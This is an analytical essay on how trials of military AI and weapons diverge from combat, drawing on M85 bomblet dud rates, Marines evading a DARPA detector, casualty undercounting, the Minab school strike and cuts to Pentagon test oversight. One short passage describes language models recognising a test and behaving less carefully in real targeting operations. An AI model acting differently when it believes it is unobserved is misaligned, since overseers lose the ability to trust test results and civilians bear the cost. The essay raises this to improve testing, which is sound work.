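Public data rarely allow a direct comparison between a weapon's test results and its results in war. The M85, an Israeli-designed bomblet that contains no AI, is an exception. An artillery shell opens several hundred metres above the ground and scatters 49 of them. Each should explode on impact, and if it doesn't, a backup mechanism should destroy it a little later. If the backup also fails, the bomblet stays on the ground as a dud, where a farmer or a child may pick it up.

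In 2006 the Norwegian armed forces fired 9,408 M85 bomblets at a test range, and 104 (1.11%) were duds. If the bomblets failed independently, the trial put the true dud rate on that range between about 0.9% and 1.3%. Israel fired M85s into southern Lebanon the same summer. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007) estimates dud rates of at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2% at three strike sites there.

Soft ground probably doesn't explain the gap. Bomblets often fail to explode in mud or thick vegetation, but the ground in Lebanon was mostly hard and lightly overgrown, and the test range was hard gravel. King and colleagues judged the conditions favourable in other ways too, because the bomblets were fairly new and the gun crews were under little stress. The failure rate could have been higher still in a war fought on muddy ground with old ammunition.

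A condition that the trials didn't test may explain part of it. The harder a gun fires a shell, the faster the shell spins, and fast spin can damage the bomblets. At the strongest charge the Norwegian guns could use, the dud rate was 1.47%. Guns with longer barrels, which Israel also has, can use a stronger charge. The Norwegians' own data contained a warning, because the dud rate rose towards the limit of what they could test, but the published average of 1.11% didn't show this.

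The trial also hardly tested the backup. The main fuze works so well on gravel that only 35 bomblets needed their self-destruct mechanism, which failed in 9 of them. That is a failure rate of 26%, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 43%. Backup failures barely affect the total dud rate on gravel. But if the main fuze failed on 20% of bomblets in soft ground, a backup that failed a quarter of the time would add about five percentage points to the dud rate.

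A drone trial can have the same weakness. The operator is the backup for the recognition software, and in easy conditions the software makes few mistakes for the operator to catch. The combined result may look excellent even if the operator would miss a quarter of them. Testers should therefore count how often the operator was needed to catch a mistake and report the operator's failure rate separately.

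The Lebanese figures have weaknesses too. King and colleagues learned of the strike sites from reports of duds, so their sample missed shells that left none. A rough calculation suggests that this can't explain the gap. At a dud rate of 1.11%, 58% of shells would leave no duds, and the rest would leave 1.3 on average. Leaving out all the shells without duds would therefore raise the apparent rate to 2.6% of bomblets, well short of 10%. The bias would be larger if duds cluster, with many from one shell and none from the next. King and colleagues also left out shells that hadn't opened properly, which would lower the apparent rate. Such shells produced 43 duds at one site alone.

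Three sites don't give an average for the whole war, and King and colleagues didn't claim one. They also took part in a campaign to ban such weapons. Norwegian People's Aid, which published the report, re-released it in September 2025 and argued that no newer cluster munition changes the main conclusions. But the British experience in Iraq in 2003 also suggests that the dud rate in combat was higher than assumed. Commanders there assumed a rate of 0.74%, while a bomb-disposal expert remembered finding two to four duds per shell, or 4% to 8%. This is one man's recollection, but at 0.74% most shells would have left no duds.

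A large sample can give a precise estimate for the test range that is badly wrong in combat, as a sample of more than 9,000 did for the M85. The M85's gap between range and combat came from spin, fuzes and gravel, and a drone's could be smaller or much larger, so testers should not simply multiply every error rate by ten.

### Marines in a cardboard box

Nobody has time to study a bomblet before it lands, but fighters who live under a drone for weeks can learn what it recognises and adapt. The drone's error rate can therefore change even in conditions that the testers tried thoroughly.

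Marines defeated a detection system in a day. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing the system to detect people approaching a squad in a city. Marines spent six days walking around in front of the sensor to supply data. On the seventh, they played a game in which they had to reach the robot and touch it without being detected, and all eight who tried succeeded. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023), two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one stripped a fir tree and held it in front of him.

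Paul Scharre tells the story in his book *Four Battlegrounds*, and his source is Phil Root, who also managed URSA. Scharre warned that the result didn't show what AI could do by 2023, and a detector built today has probably learned from far more varied pictures of people. The game also had only eight attempts. Even if they had been independent, they would show only that the detection rate was below about 31%, and they weren't independent, because some of the Marines hid under the same box.

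The comparison is unusually clean, though. The detector had learned from a squad of Marines in front of the same kind of sensor, and the main change was that the Marines were now trying to get past it. Even with six more days of data on Marines walking, the detector would probably still have been defeated.

Developers can respond by adding somersaults, boxes and branches to the training data. In a town, this could shift the risk from soldiers to civilians. Residents carry boxes home from the market and gather branches for fuel, and software trained to look for fighters behind boxes and branches may start marking these residents as fighters. Lowering the detection threshold has a similar effect. Testers should therefore measure the false-positive rate again after every change, with new role players, even if the change was only meant to improve the detection of fighters.

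They can also build adaptation into the trial. The role players who act as fighters could spend a week under the same drone, learn each evening which of them it had found, and earn a bonus for every hour it failed to mark them as fighters. If recall fell from 90% on Monday to 55% on Friday, Friday's figure would better predict recall in a long war. It might still be too high, since fighters whose lives depend on avoiding detection will try harder than role players working for a bonus.

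Residents also adapt. After the first strikes, they may stop carrying long objects and stay indoors at dusk, which would reduce mistakes. They may also run whenever they hear a motor, or hang sheets across an alley to hide from the drone, and the software could classify either behavior as that of fighters taking cover. Some may start carrying white cloth, but if the software learns to classify people with white cloth as civilians, fighters will soon carry it too.

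### When fighters look like residents

In the mock town, the fighters carried dummy rifles in plain view, but many real fighters hide their weapons and dress like civilians. The laws of war forbid killing or wounding an enemy by pretending to be a civilian, but testers can't assume that every fighter obeys them.

In the earlier trial, which had 50 sightings of fighters and 450 of residents, the software found 90% of the fighters and wrongly marked 2% of the residents. If the fighters in 20 of those 50 sightings looked and behaved exactly like residents, the software would still find 27 of the other 30 but would mark these 20 no more often than it marks residents, so it would find only about 55% of the fighters overall. To get back to 90%, it would have to mark at least 15 of the 20, even if it found all of the other 30. Because nothing distinguishes those 20 from residents, it would then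 also mark three-quarters of the residents, about 338 of the 450.

Better software can't tell fighters from residents if the sensor picks up no difference between them. It will mark both at the same rate, so whatever the threshold, the share of its marks that are correct will equal the share of fighters among the people it observes. If one person in a hundred in ordinary clothes is a fighter, 99 of every 100 marks on such people will be wrong.

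Fighters can rarely imitate civilians perfectly for long, because at some point they have to take out a rifle, fire a rocket or bury a bomb. The evidence that still distinguishes them from residents is mostly conduct like this, and it may last only seconds. Testers can measure how long the software takes to mark someone after a weapon appears, and how many residents it marks for similar movements, such as lifting a pipe or digging a drain. A longer record of where someone goes might also help, but it could mislead, since a civilian may visit a fighters' house every evening to see his brother.

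For everyone else, the correct output is "unknown". Under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a person counts as a civilian in case of doubt. A programme that requires 90% recall against all fighters gives the developer a reason to ignore that doubt. A better programme would set a minimum recall only for fighters who carry weapons openly, and report recall against hidden fighters separately. Testers should then expect recall against hidden fighters to be low and, if it is high, check how many residents the software marked as fighters.

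### When the system recognises the test

Some language models can infer from the wording or neatness of a task that they are probably being tested, and may then behave differently. A targeting assistant might check carefully whether a building is occupied when the scenario looks staged, but less carefully during a real operation. In the formula, "looks like a test" is then a condition with a share of nearly 100% in the trial and nearly zero in the war, so more trials of the same kind only make the wrong estimate more precise. Testers can reduce the difference by replaying real messages with their errors and gaps, or by slipping test cases into ordinary work. They can also compare cases in which the model mentions a test with cases in which it doesn't, although a model may suspect a test without mentioning it. A model may also mistake a real operation for an exercise and recommend a strike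 it would otherwise have questioned, because it assumes that nobody is in the building.

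## Learning from use in war: monitoring, casualty data and their gaps

No trial can include every condition of a war, so one response is to keep testing the drone after troops have it. The army would issue it to a few units at first, log what it does, watch for changes in conditions, retest it when they change, and return to an earlier version of the software if a new one performs badly.

### Testing after fielding

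A staged release limits how many people a fault can hurt before somebody notices it. Suppose the army starts with five drones, uses them only for searching, and films 100 residents a day with each. After six days it has filmed 3,000 encounters. If analysts check them all and find no mistakes, they can rule out an error rate of 1 in 1,000 in that town, provided errors don't cluster. The army can then issue fifty drones, and later arm some of them.

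A new version of the software can run in "shadow mode" first. It processes the same live video as the old version, but the operator doesn't see the boxes it draws. Analysts then check only the people the two versions label differently, which saves a lot of work but misses every mistake both versions make.

To explain a mistake later, analysts need the video, the software's score for each person, the software version, and a record of what the operator saw and did. A search drone can bring all this back, but an attack drone that explodes on its target has to send it by radio during the flight. Jamming that cuts the radio link also cuts the recording, so the missing logs will tend to come from the most difficult flights.

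Drift is a distribution shift that develops during use. Suppose that in the trial the software gave 80% of people a low score, 15% a middling one and 5% a high one, and that in the third week of the war the shares are 60%, 25% and 15%. Banks check their credit-scoring models for such changes with the population stability index:

$$\text{PSI} = \sum_i (w_i - t_i)\,\ln\frac{w_i}{t_i}$$

Here $t_i$ is the share of people in score band $i$ in the trial and $w_i$ is the share in the war. The result is 0.22. The banks' rule of thumb is that a value above 0.1 is worth looking into and a value above 0.25 is a serious change. The calculation is easy because it doesn't require knowing who the people were. For the same reason, the army can't use it to tell whether more fighters have arrived or more residents are carrying pipes.

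Some triggers for retesting are simple, such as a new camera, a new region or a retrained model. A trigger based on mistakes is harder to apply. The army might decide to ground the drone if more than 2% of its strikes hit a resident by mistake, but it has to choose that figure before the war, give someone the authority to enforce it against a commander who wants to keep flying, and count the mistakes.

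Returning to an earlier version also takes preparation. The old software has to run on the current hardware and reach every drone over poor radio links. If fighters have learned to evade it, it may now be worse than the new version. The drones then need a safer mode, such as recording video without drawing boxes.

The Department of Defense asks for most of this in Manual 5000.101. Programme managers must set the criteria that will trigger more operational testing after fielding. Test strategies must include a monitoring plan and the measures that testers will recheck as sensors, data feeds and threats change. Test organisations must document unexpected outcomes in the field, enable "timely detection of data drift", and support automatic alerts and a return to earlier versions or safer modes. The manual sets no thresholds and doesn't explain how to find out whether the people a system detected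 were civilians.

The manual's exclusion of generative AI also matters more once a system is in use. The Pentagon's main targeting platform, Maven Smart System, uses the language model Claude. In February 2026, after a dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon said it would phase Claude out. Palantir, which builds the platform, says its software can work with many models, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* That makes a replacement easier to install, but the new model could summarise an intelligence report differently. Replacing the model ought to trigger a retest, but the manual doesn't require one.

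### What the camera sees after a strike

A drone's log can show that a munition landed within a metre of its aim point and that somebody fell, though it rarely shows who. The trackers in the mock town made it possible to identify that person in seconds, but in a war someone has to find the family or visit the house, perhaps months later and in territory the army doesn't control.

Armies check the results of their strikes. American forces do this through battle damage assessment, which has three stages. According to Cohen's CNN report, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, the first two cover basic questions, such as whether the strike hit and damaged its intended target. In the third, analysts review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened and how it affected the wider mission. A strike on a misidentified building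 can count as a success in the first two stages, because the missile hit the building the planners had targeted.

### Counting the dead from the air and on the ground

The American-led coalition against the Islamic State recorded civilian deaths in 89 of its more than 14,000 air strikes in Iraq, or about one in 157. For *The Uncounted* (2017), in The New York Times, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal surveyed strikes on the ground in three areas of northern Iraq. They found civilian deaths in one strike in five, 31 times the coalition's rate, according to Democracy Now! (2017).

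The result held when they changed the distance within which they counted strikes. An extract in Transform Defence's *The human tragedies of 'precision' bombings* (2018) gives the figures for a limit of 600 metres: 65 strikes, 15 of which killed at least 54 civilians in total. With a sample of that size, the true rate for such strikes could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 35%, far above the coalition's 0.6%.

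The choice of places may explain part of the gap, since strikes on empty desert kill fewer civilians than strikes on towns, but it probably can't explain most of it. If one in five strikes in areas like these killed a civilian, 445 such strikes would account for all 89 of the coalition's cases. The coalition's count could then be complete only if such areas received about 3% of its strikes and no strike elsewhere killed a civilian.

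The coalition relied mostly on video analysis and its own strike records, according to The Week's *America-led airstrikes are killing a staggering number of Iraqi civilians*. Overhead video can't show people inside buildings. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, noted in its interview with the two reporters that the coalition had not responded publicly three weeks after publication.

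Airwars and Amnesty International later concluded that coalition air and artillery strikes had killed at least 1,600 civilians over four months in Raqqa, the Syrian city that the coalition's allies retook in 2017. That is more than ten times the American tally. The Intercept (2019) reports that Amnesty interviewed more than 400 witnesses and survivors and directly verified 641 of the deaths. For the others, the groups had multiple reports that they considered very strong. The 641 verified deaths alone are about four times the American figure.

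The New York Times examined the Pentagon's own casualty assessments and visited more than 100 sites. The military had counted 1,417 civilian deaths in the air war in Iraq and Syria. The newspaper found hundreds more, and many allegations that officials had dismissed after barely looking into them. It also reported that officials admitted they had never analysed the assessments together to look for patterns. Such an analysis might show, for example, that families are mistaken for fighters most often at dusk, which the file on a single strike could not show. Testers could use that pattern to choose the next trial.

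Counts on the ground also have errors. They can be too high because relatives may describe a dead fighter as a civilian, or too low because researchers can't interview a family if all its members died. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a tenfold or thirtyfold difference.

None of these studies measured the error rate of AI, but an army that monitored its drone in the same way would learn very little. Suppose one strike in five kills a civilian, and the army records only one in 31 of those strikes. The drone's recorded error rate would be about 0.65%, so a rule that grounds it at 2% would not take effect.

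Undercounting can also make the more dangerous of two weapons look safer. Suppose an old drone kills residents in 10 of 100 strikes on villages where neighbours report half of such cases, so the army records five. A new drone kills residents in 20 of 100 strikes on a ruined city where the army learns of only one case in ten, so it records two. The army's records would then show the new drone killing residents in less than half as many strikes as the old one, when it actually does so in twice as many.

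The uncounted mistakes may then enter the next model's training data. If the developer trains it on the new drone's strikes, 98 of the 100 will be labelled "fighter", 18 of them wrongly. The software would learn that people like those 18 are targets.

### The school at Minab

At least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern city of Minab between about 11:15 and 11:30 a.m. on February 28, 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. Bombs had begun to fall on Tehran at about 9:40, and teachers were phoning parents to collect their children. The calls brought more people to the school, and some of the parents who came died there.

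Iranian state media reported 168 deaths. In April the local prosecutor lowered the toll to 156, including 120 pupils. Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. Its count agrees closely with the prosecutor's, but the two aren't fully independent because Airwars drew partly on Iranian media.

The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring base of the Revolutionary Guard. Between 2013 and 2016 the Iranians fenced it off, removed watchtowers, opened three public entrances, painted a sports field on the asphalt and decorated the walls in blue and pink. All of this was visible in satellite images, according to Just Security, and the school also had a website.

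The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. It has said that the attack "correlated" with its strikes on the base, and Cohen's sources say that within a week the first two stages of damage assessment pointed to an American strike. President Trump said in June, "I don't think it was us." In July he conceded that old intelligence or an American mistake might have caused it.

Most of what the public knows about the cause comes from anonymous officials. In March, KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* carried CNN's account of the preliminary findings. According to those findings, Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates using outdated information from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

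A letter from 25 senators, which the Office of Senator Schiff (2026) released in July, summarises later reports. According to those reports, an analyst noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a tool that was not connected to the main targeting database. Analysts reviewed the site several more times, but nobody updated the database. An American official gave a similar account of the analyst's discovery in Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026).

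The Pentagon's target-development platform also had alerts telling users to recheck old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Cohen reports that senior commanders bypassed these alerts. Two of his sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The senators pointed out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war.

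AI's role is less clear. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, writes that media reports citing American officials blamed over-reliance on AI as well as the old intelligence and the ignored warnings. Former military officials told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that the people who compiled the target lists were at fault. The base was a "deliberate" target, meaning planners chose it in advance, while AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti adds that software comparing old and new satellite images could have detected the walls and the entrance, and that nobody has established whether reviewers asked for such a check. If they didn't, the error was partly due to using too little AI.

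The New York Times (2026) reports that investigators examined whether AI models or other software had caused the mistake. It adds that Claude helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets. Even if no software chose the school, the Maven platform may have sped up a strike based on a bad record. CSIS credits Maven with helping American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as was possible before. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very little time to review each case.

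Palantir places the responsibility with its customers. Louis Mosley, who runs its British and European business, told the BBC that "there is always a human that makes the ultimate decision". In the version published by MyJoyOnline, Mosley was asked about officers under pressure to approve whatever the platform suggests, and he called that a question for the military. In Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, the company's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, largely deferred to the Pentagon's investigation.

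By November 26, the Pentagon had still not released the findings of that investigation. A White House spokesperson had said on March 10 that the department would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. The investigating officer submitted a version in April, and Central Command kept it for further review. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to hold the report back until after the November 3 midterm elections. In 2021, by contrast, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility for a drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul and to give details of the operation.

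The military may not have learned much internally either. As of early July, nobody had ordered the third stage of damage assessment, an omission Cohen's sources called unprecedented for such a prominent strike. They also said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with those involved, so commanders who were still bombing Iran couldn't use them to avoid the same mistake. An American official disputed part of this, saying the independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage and the two could not run at the same time.

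One of Cohen's sources suggested that an episode a year earlier had discouraged the review. A third-stage assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the DIA's director later lost his job. If the source is right, the people best able to supply ground truth had a reason not to look for it.

### What a range trial could have caught

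A range trial could have shown whether recognition software mistakes schools for barracks, especially schools on former bases, or whether its confidence is too high on unfamiliar buildings. As far as anyone has reported, the label at Minab came from an old database entry, so the missiles would still have hit the school even if the software had scored 100% in the trial.

| Fault | Would a range trial of recognition software find it? | A test that might |
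| --- | --- | --- |
| Software labels a school as a barracks | Yes, if the images include such schools | More images of converted buildings |
| Operator accepts a wrong label | Only if operators take part | Planted errors during long sessions |
| Database lists a building's former use | No | Comparing a sample of entries with recent images |
| Analyst's correction never reaches the database | No | Entering a correction and following it |
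| Commander overrides a warning about old data | No | A rehearsal with wartime deadlines |

The drift monitor wouldn't have helped either, because it detects changes in the data, and the data stayed the same when the building changed.

Testers can find such faults by testing the whole targeting process. They might take 1,000 entries from a practice target list, alter 20 so that they describe a building's former use, and ask a headquarters to prepare strikes on all 1,000 in a day. If 12 of the 20 reach the final list, the process has caught only 40% of the outdated entries, however well each piece of software works. The testers should also count how many entries carry warnings. If 600 of the 1,000 do, the staff will probably learn to dismiss them, and improving the test result would require fewer warnings or more reviewers.

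Such a trial covers many data sources. Central Command's version of Maven Smart System drew on 179 in 2024, according to CSIS, and the number has grown since. Any of them might be out of date. Testers can't check every entry, but they can check a few hundred at random and report what share no longer matches conditions on the ground.

A trial that measures only how quickly a staff produces targets can hide what is lost when people are removed from the process. CSIS cites an assessment in which an American corps using the platform matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Some of those 2,000 were doing work that a computer does better, but others may have been in a position to point out that a building had a playground.

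Comparing old and new images of each target needn't take long. If an analyst spent half an hour on each, the first day's 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or about a month for three analysts. The half hour is a guess, and a proper review may take several times longer. Even so, Human Rights Watch (2026) notes that the laws of war require an attacker to do everything feasible to verify a target, and this comparison seems to have been feasible for fixed sites that had been on a list for years.

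People who spot an error also need a way to report it. In July, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) published a letter asking the Pentagon which formal procedures analysts have for reporting doubts about a target, and what happens next. Testers could ask the same questions before a war and then try out the procedures.

### Fewer people to find out

In late 2022, at the direction of Congress, the Pentagon created the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to help reduce harm to civilians. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has since cut its staff by about 90%, and Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties has shrunk from ten people to one, according to Politico figures that Air Force Times repeated in March 2026.

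The centre had been updating the no-strike lists, which record hospitals, schools, mosques and other protected sites. Wes Bryant, who led the centre's work on assessing civilian harm, told the Associated Press that the cuts stopped the updates, and that people in the Pentagon already knew the list was out of date. Another former official called the Minab strike a natural result of the cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the database had been wrong for about a decade, under several administrations, and nobody has shown that the centre would have got to this school's entry in time.

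The loss of feedback is easier to show. American forces launched more than 11,000 strikes on Iran in the first weeks of the war. At one hour per strike, one person working full time would need more than five years to investigate them all, and ten people would need about six months. Cutting the staff who do this work reduces what the military learns after a weapon is used in war, just as cuts to the Pentagon's testing office reduce what it learns beforehand.

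A small team could still estimate how often strikes kill civilians by investigating a random sample of strikes instead of waiting for complaints. If it looked thoroughly into 300 strikes and found that 15 had killed civilians, the rate for the whole campaign would probably be between 3% and 8%. This estimate would be a far better guide than a long list of cases that happened to reach the news. But the team would need access to witnesses, and in Iran the government shut down the internet on the first day of the war and kept most foreign journalists out.

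Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards", whether a person or a machine made the decision. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that would help prevent civilian harm, so developers don't supply them.

### Ukraine as a testing ground

Developers can learn faster in an ongoing war. In July 2025 Brave1, a state-backed Ukrainian group that supports defence technology, announced a scheme called Test in Ukraine. Foreign companies send their weapons and train Ukrainian crews online. The crews then try the weapons at the front and report back. Ukrainian companies also test their own products at the front, and often change them within weeks.

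Use in war shows whether a drone survives jamming, cold and mud, whether a tired soldier can operate it, and whether its software recognises a vehicle under a net. Few test ranges can reproduce all of these conditions, and none has an enemy trying as hard to defeat the drone.

Data from the front provide much less evidence about how the software treats residents, because most of them have left. Suppose a drone films 10,000 people near the front and only 100 are civilians. Even if the software cleared all 100, its false-positive rate could still be as high as about 3%. In a city with few fighters, a rate near that limit would mean that most of the people the software marked as fighters were residents.

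The results also depend on the operators. Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times said it leaves the final decision to strike to a person. The drone maker Ihor Matviyuk said this was to keep civilians from being hit, but he also supports relying on operators less and less. A good record with operators in charge would be weak evidence of how a version without them would perform.

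Ukrainian units record many of their strikes, partly because they earn points for hits confirmed on video and can exchange the points for equipment. This gives developers a large supply of footage of successful attacks. Units earn no points when a drone correctly leaves people alone, so the footage is much less useful for measuring false positives. Civilians still live within reach of drones in places like Kherson. Footage of how they move and take cover, with careful checks on who they were, would be more useful for testing urban systems than many more videos of burning tanks.

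Using a war in this way is ethically difficult. Role players in the mock town can refuse to take part, and a review board can stop the trial, but residents near the front have neither protection. They bear the risk of the drone's mistakes, while the company gets the data and can sell the weapon elsewhere as proven in combat. An elected government may be entitled to accept some of that risk for its citizens, but it has a weaker claim to consent on behalf of people under occupation, who had no say and may be near the targets.

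Defenders of the practice reply that people also die when a better weapon is withheld. If a new drone would save ten people a month, another three months of range trials would lead to thirty more deaths, unless the trials found a fault that would have killed more. Ukraine didn't choose to be invaded, and the alternative to a drone may be an artillery shell, which can't distinguish civilians from soldiers.

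Recording how a new drone performs adds little risk for residents if the crew would otherwise have attacked the same trench with an older one, and discarding the data would help nobody. Collecting data is much harder to justify when it changes what the crew does, for example if a company asks the crew to leave the software in control for longer, or to fly over a village because open fields have become too easy for the software. Residents are unlikely to have agreed to that. An army that does it anyway owes them at least a serious effort to find out whom the software misidentified.

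## Who decides what is tested, and why trials become unrepresentative

The people who plan a trial usually know that it differs from a war, but they still leave out difficult scenes. They sometimes do this to make a product look good, but probably more often because the scenes are slow or dangerous to stage, or because the contract doesn't require them.

Because the error rate depends on the mix of conditions, small omissions can change the result a lot. If the drone's software wrongly marks 1% of residents by day and 9% at dusk, and rain cancels the testers' two evening sessions, they will measure an error rate of 1%, while a platoon that flies a quarter of its missions at dusk will get 3%.

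### How difficult scenes drop out

Developers have the most to gain from easy test scenes and know best which ones are easy. In 1984 the US Army destroyed a dummy warhead with an interceptor in a missile-defence experiment. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, later found that the Army had heated the target before launch and made it fly side-on, so that the interceptor's sensor could find it more easily. Such help is reasonable in an early engineering test, but it misleads when officials treat the hit as evidence of how the interceptor would perform in war. In the Army's security-robot assessment, the testers gave companies milder help by telling them what was about to happen and letting them position their robots.

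Scripts can distort a trial even when no company is involved. In the American war game Millennium Challenge 2002, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers refloated the ships and then restricted what Van Riper could do, because troops were waiting to train and stopping would have wasted the rest of an expensive exercise. Drone testers would face the same choice if, on the first day of a week-long trial, the fighters found a hiding place that would defeat the software all week. The testers could ban the hiding place and collect the planned data, but they should then report the software's failure alongside the later results.

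Safety rules protect people from the systems being tested. DARPA's triage contest ended a run if a robot hit a casualty. For the same reason, an armed drone gets its final score on a range without people, so the test can't show whether it would mistake a civilian for a fighter. Testers can't relax these rules, but they can list the scenes the rules excluded, so that a commander doesn't read "no civilians hit" as evidence that the drone is safe around civilians.

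The operational test often comes last, so it loses time when earlier work runs late. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) describes programmes that begin with optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will do in testing, then find defects late, which adds to costs and delays. GAO also found that the policies covering most weapons spending largely fail to involve testers early. At that stage, testers could still ask for trials in a second town or over a month of evenings. If they ask when the programme is already a year late, its manager has an obvious reason to refuse.

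Testing at familiar sites saves time, but developers get to know the sites. Suppose a company tries ten versions of its software on the same 450 civilian sightings, and each version has a true false-positive rate of 2%. Each should make about nine mistakes, though the number will vary by chance. If the versions' mistakes are unrelated, the best of the ten will typically make about five. The company picks that one and reports a rate of about 1%, even though it is no better than the others. Researchers using the MSTAR radar data reused backgrounds in a similar way, and their networks learned the backgrounds.

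All these omissions are easier when the requirements don't mention civilians. If the contract demands only that the drone find 90% of fighters, a tester who asks for a crowded market is asking for something the army hasn't ordered. The Pentagon's manual on testing AI doesn't mention civilians either. A contract could instead require the company to show, with 95% confidence, that the software marks fewer than 1 in 1,000 residents in crowds at dusk. The testers would need about 3,000 such encounters without a mistake, and they could point to the contract if someone tried to cancel the evening flights.

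### Independent testing and the American office

The usual remedy is to assign the trial to people who don't lose money or promotion if the system fails. The American services have test organisations separate from the offices that buy the weapons. The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees them. It must approve operational test plans for major programmes, and it reports to the defence secretary and Congress.

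Congress created the office in 1983. A letter from the Office of Senator Warren (2026) criticising recent cuts traces that decision to the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the test failures of the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun that used radar to find its targets. The Pentagon cancelled the gun in 1985 after further trials. According to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026), the testing office gained responsibility for live-fire testing in 1986, after Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armoured vehicle.

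Independence solves only part of the problem. An outside tester can refuse a plan without dusk flights, but it still depends on the developer to explain how the software works and on the army to say where it will fight. The office's legal mandate is to find out whether weapons work for troops, not to advocate for residents, so it will measure harm to civilians only if someone includes that harm in the definition of whether a weapon works.

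In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut what he called redundant and non-essential functions. He estimated savings of $300 million a year. His order allowed for 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Air Force Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon's testing office in half, appoints new leader*. The office had 126 authorised civilian posts at the time, of which 106 were filled, as Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), published in June, shows how the posts changed:

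| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Whole office | 126 | 30 | 45 |

The rows for May add up to only 89 posts. The other 37 may have belonged to two directorates that the office abolished, one of which handled emerging technologies, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). Of the 15 posts restored by January, ten went to space and cyber. Land warfare, which would most naturally handle a drone that searches towns, got one back.

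The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 since 2021. Some removals were routine, because testing had finished or the Pentagon had cancelled or merged the programme. In other cases the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Even with the shorter list, each authorised post now covers almost four programmes instead of two. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes outside their expertise, or both. They said this raised the risk that troops would get weapons with "undocumented operational shortfalls".

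GAO reported a higher risk of faulty weapons reaching troops, but no confirmed case. The absence of a case is weak reassurance, because the office that would have documented it, DOT&E, has shrunk. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E maintains that it still ensures adequate testing and independent evaluations.

The office may oversee a smaller share of AI systems than of tanks or ships. The Pentagon has a faster route for prototypes and quick fielding, called the middle tier of acquisition. In February 2026, the office oversaw 15 of the roughly 110 programmes on this route. Its staff feared that the services could use the route to avoid operational and live-fire tests. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the law should explicitly require the office to oversee these programmes.

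Outsiders also have less to check. In 2026 the Pentagon withdrew 25 years of unclassified annual test reports from public view, arguing that other countries could use AI to search them for American weaknesses, according to Babel's *Pentagon closes access to weapons test reports*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting. The worry has some basis, since AI is good at combining scattered details. But the same reports let Congress, journalists and rival engineers see when a trial had left something out. POGO, a group that monitors government spending, found in mid-August that the files were still online but unlinked, and published copies.

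### The 2026 AI strategy

In January, the Department of War (2026) published an AI strategy that lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the "blockers" the department wants to remove. The strategy created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. It also directed the Pentagon's chief AI office to arrange with companies for troops to have the latest models within 30 days of public release. Secretary Hegseth wrote in the strategy that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

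The board can waive only non-statutory requirements, but that limit protects less than it seems to. A statute requires the testing office to approve operational test plans for major programmes. The manual on testing AI and the directive on autonomous weapons, however, are department policy, so the board could apparently waive much of what they require. Statute may require few tests of a cheap search drone, or of a language model added to an existing targeting tool.

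Parts of the strategy could improve testing. It calls for giving operators tools, collecting their comments within days and updating the software quickly, which resembles the early, repeated testing with users that GAO recommends. It also funds work on simulation. But its measures for projects are speed of deployment, usage and "mission impact". The department could define mission impact to include harm to civilians, though the strategy doesn't require this.

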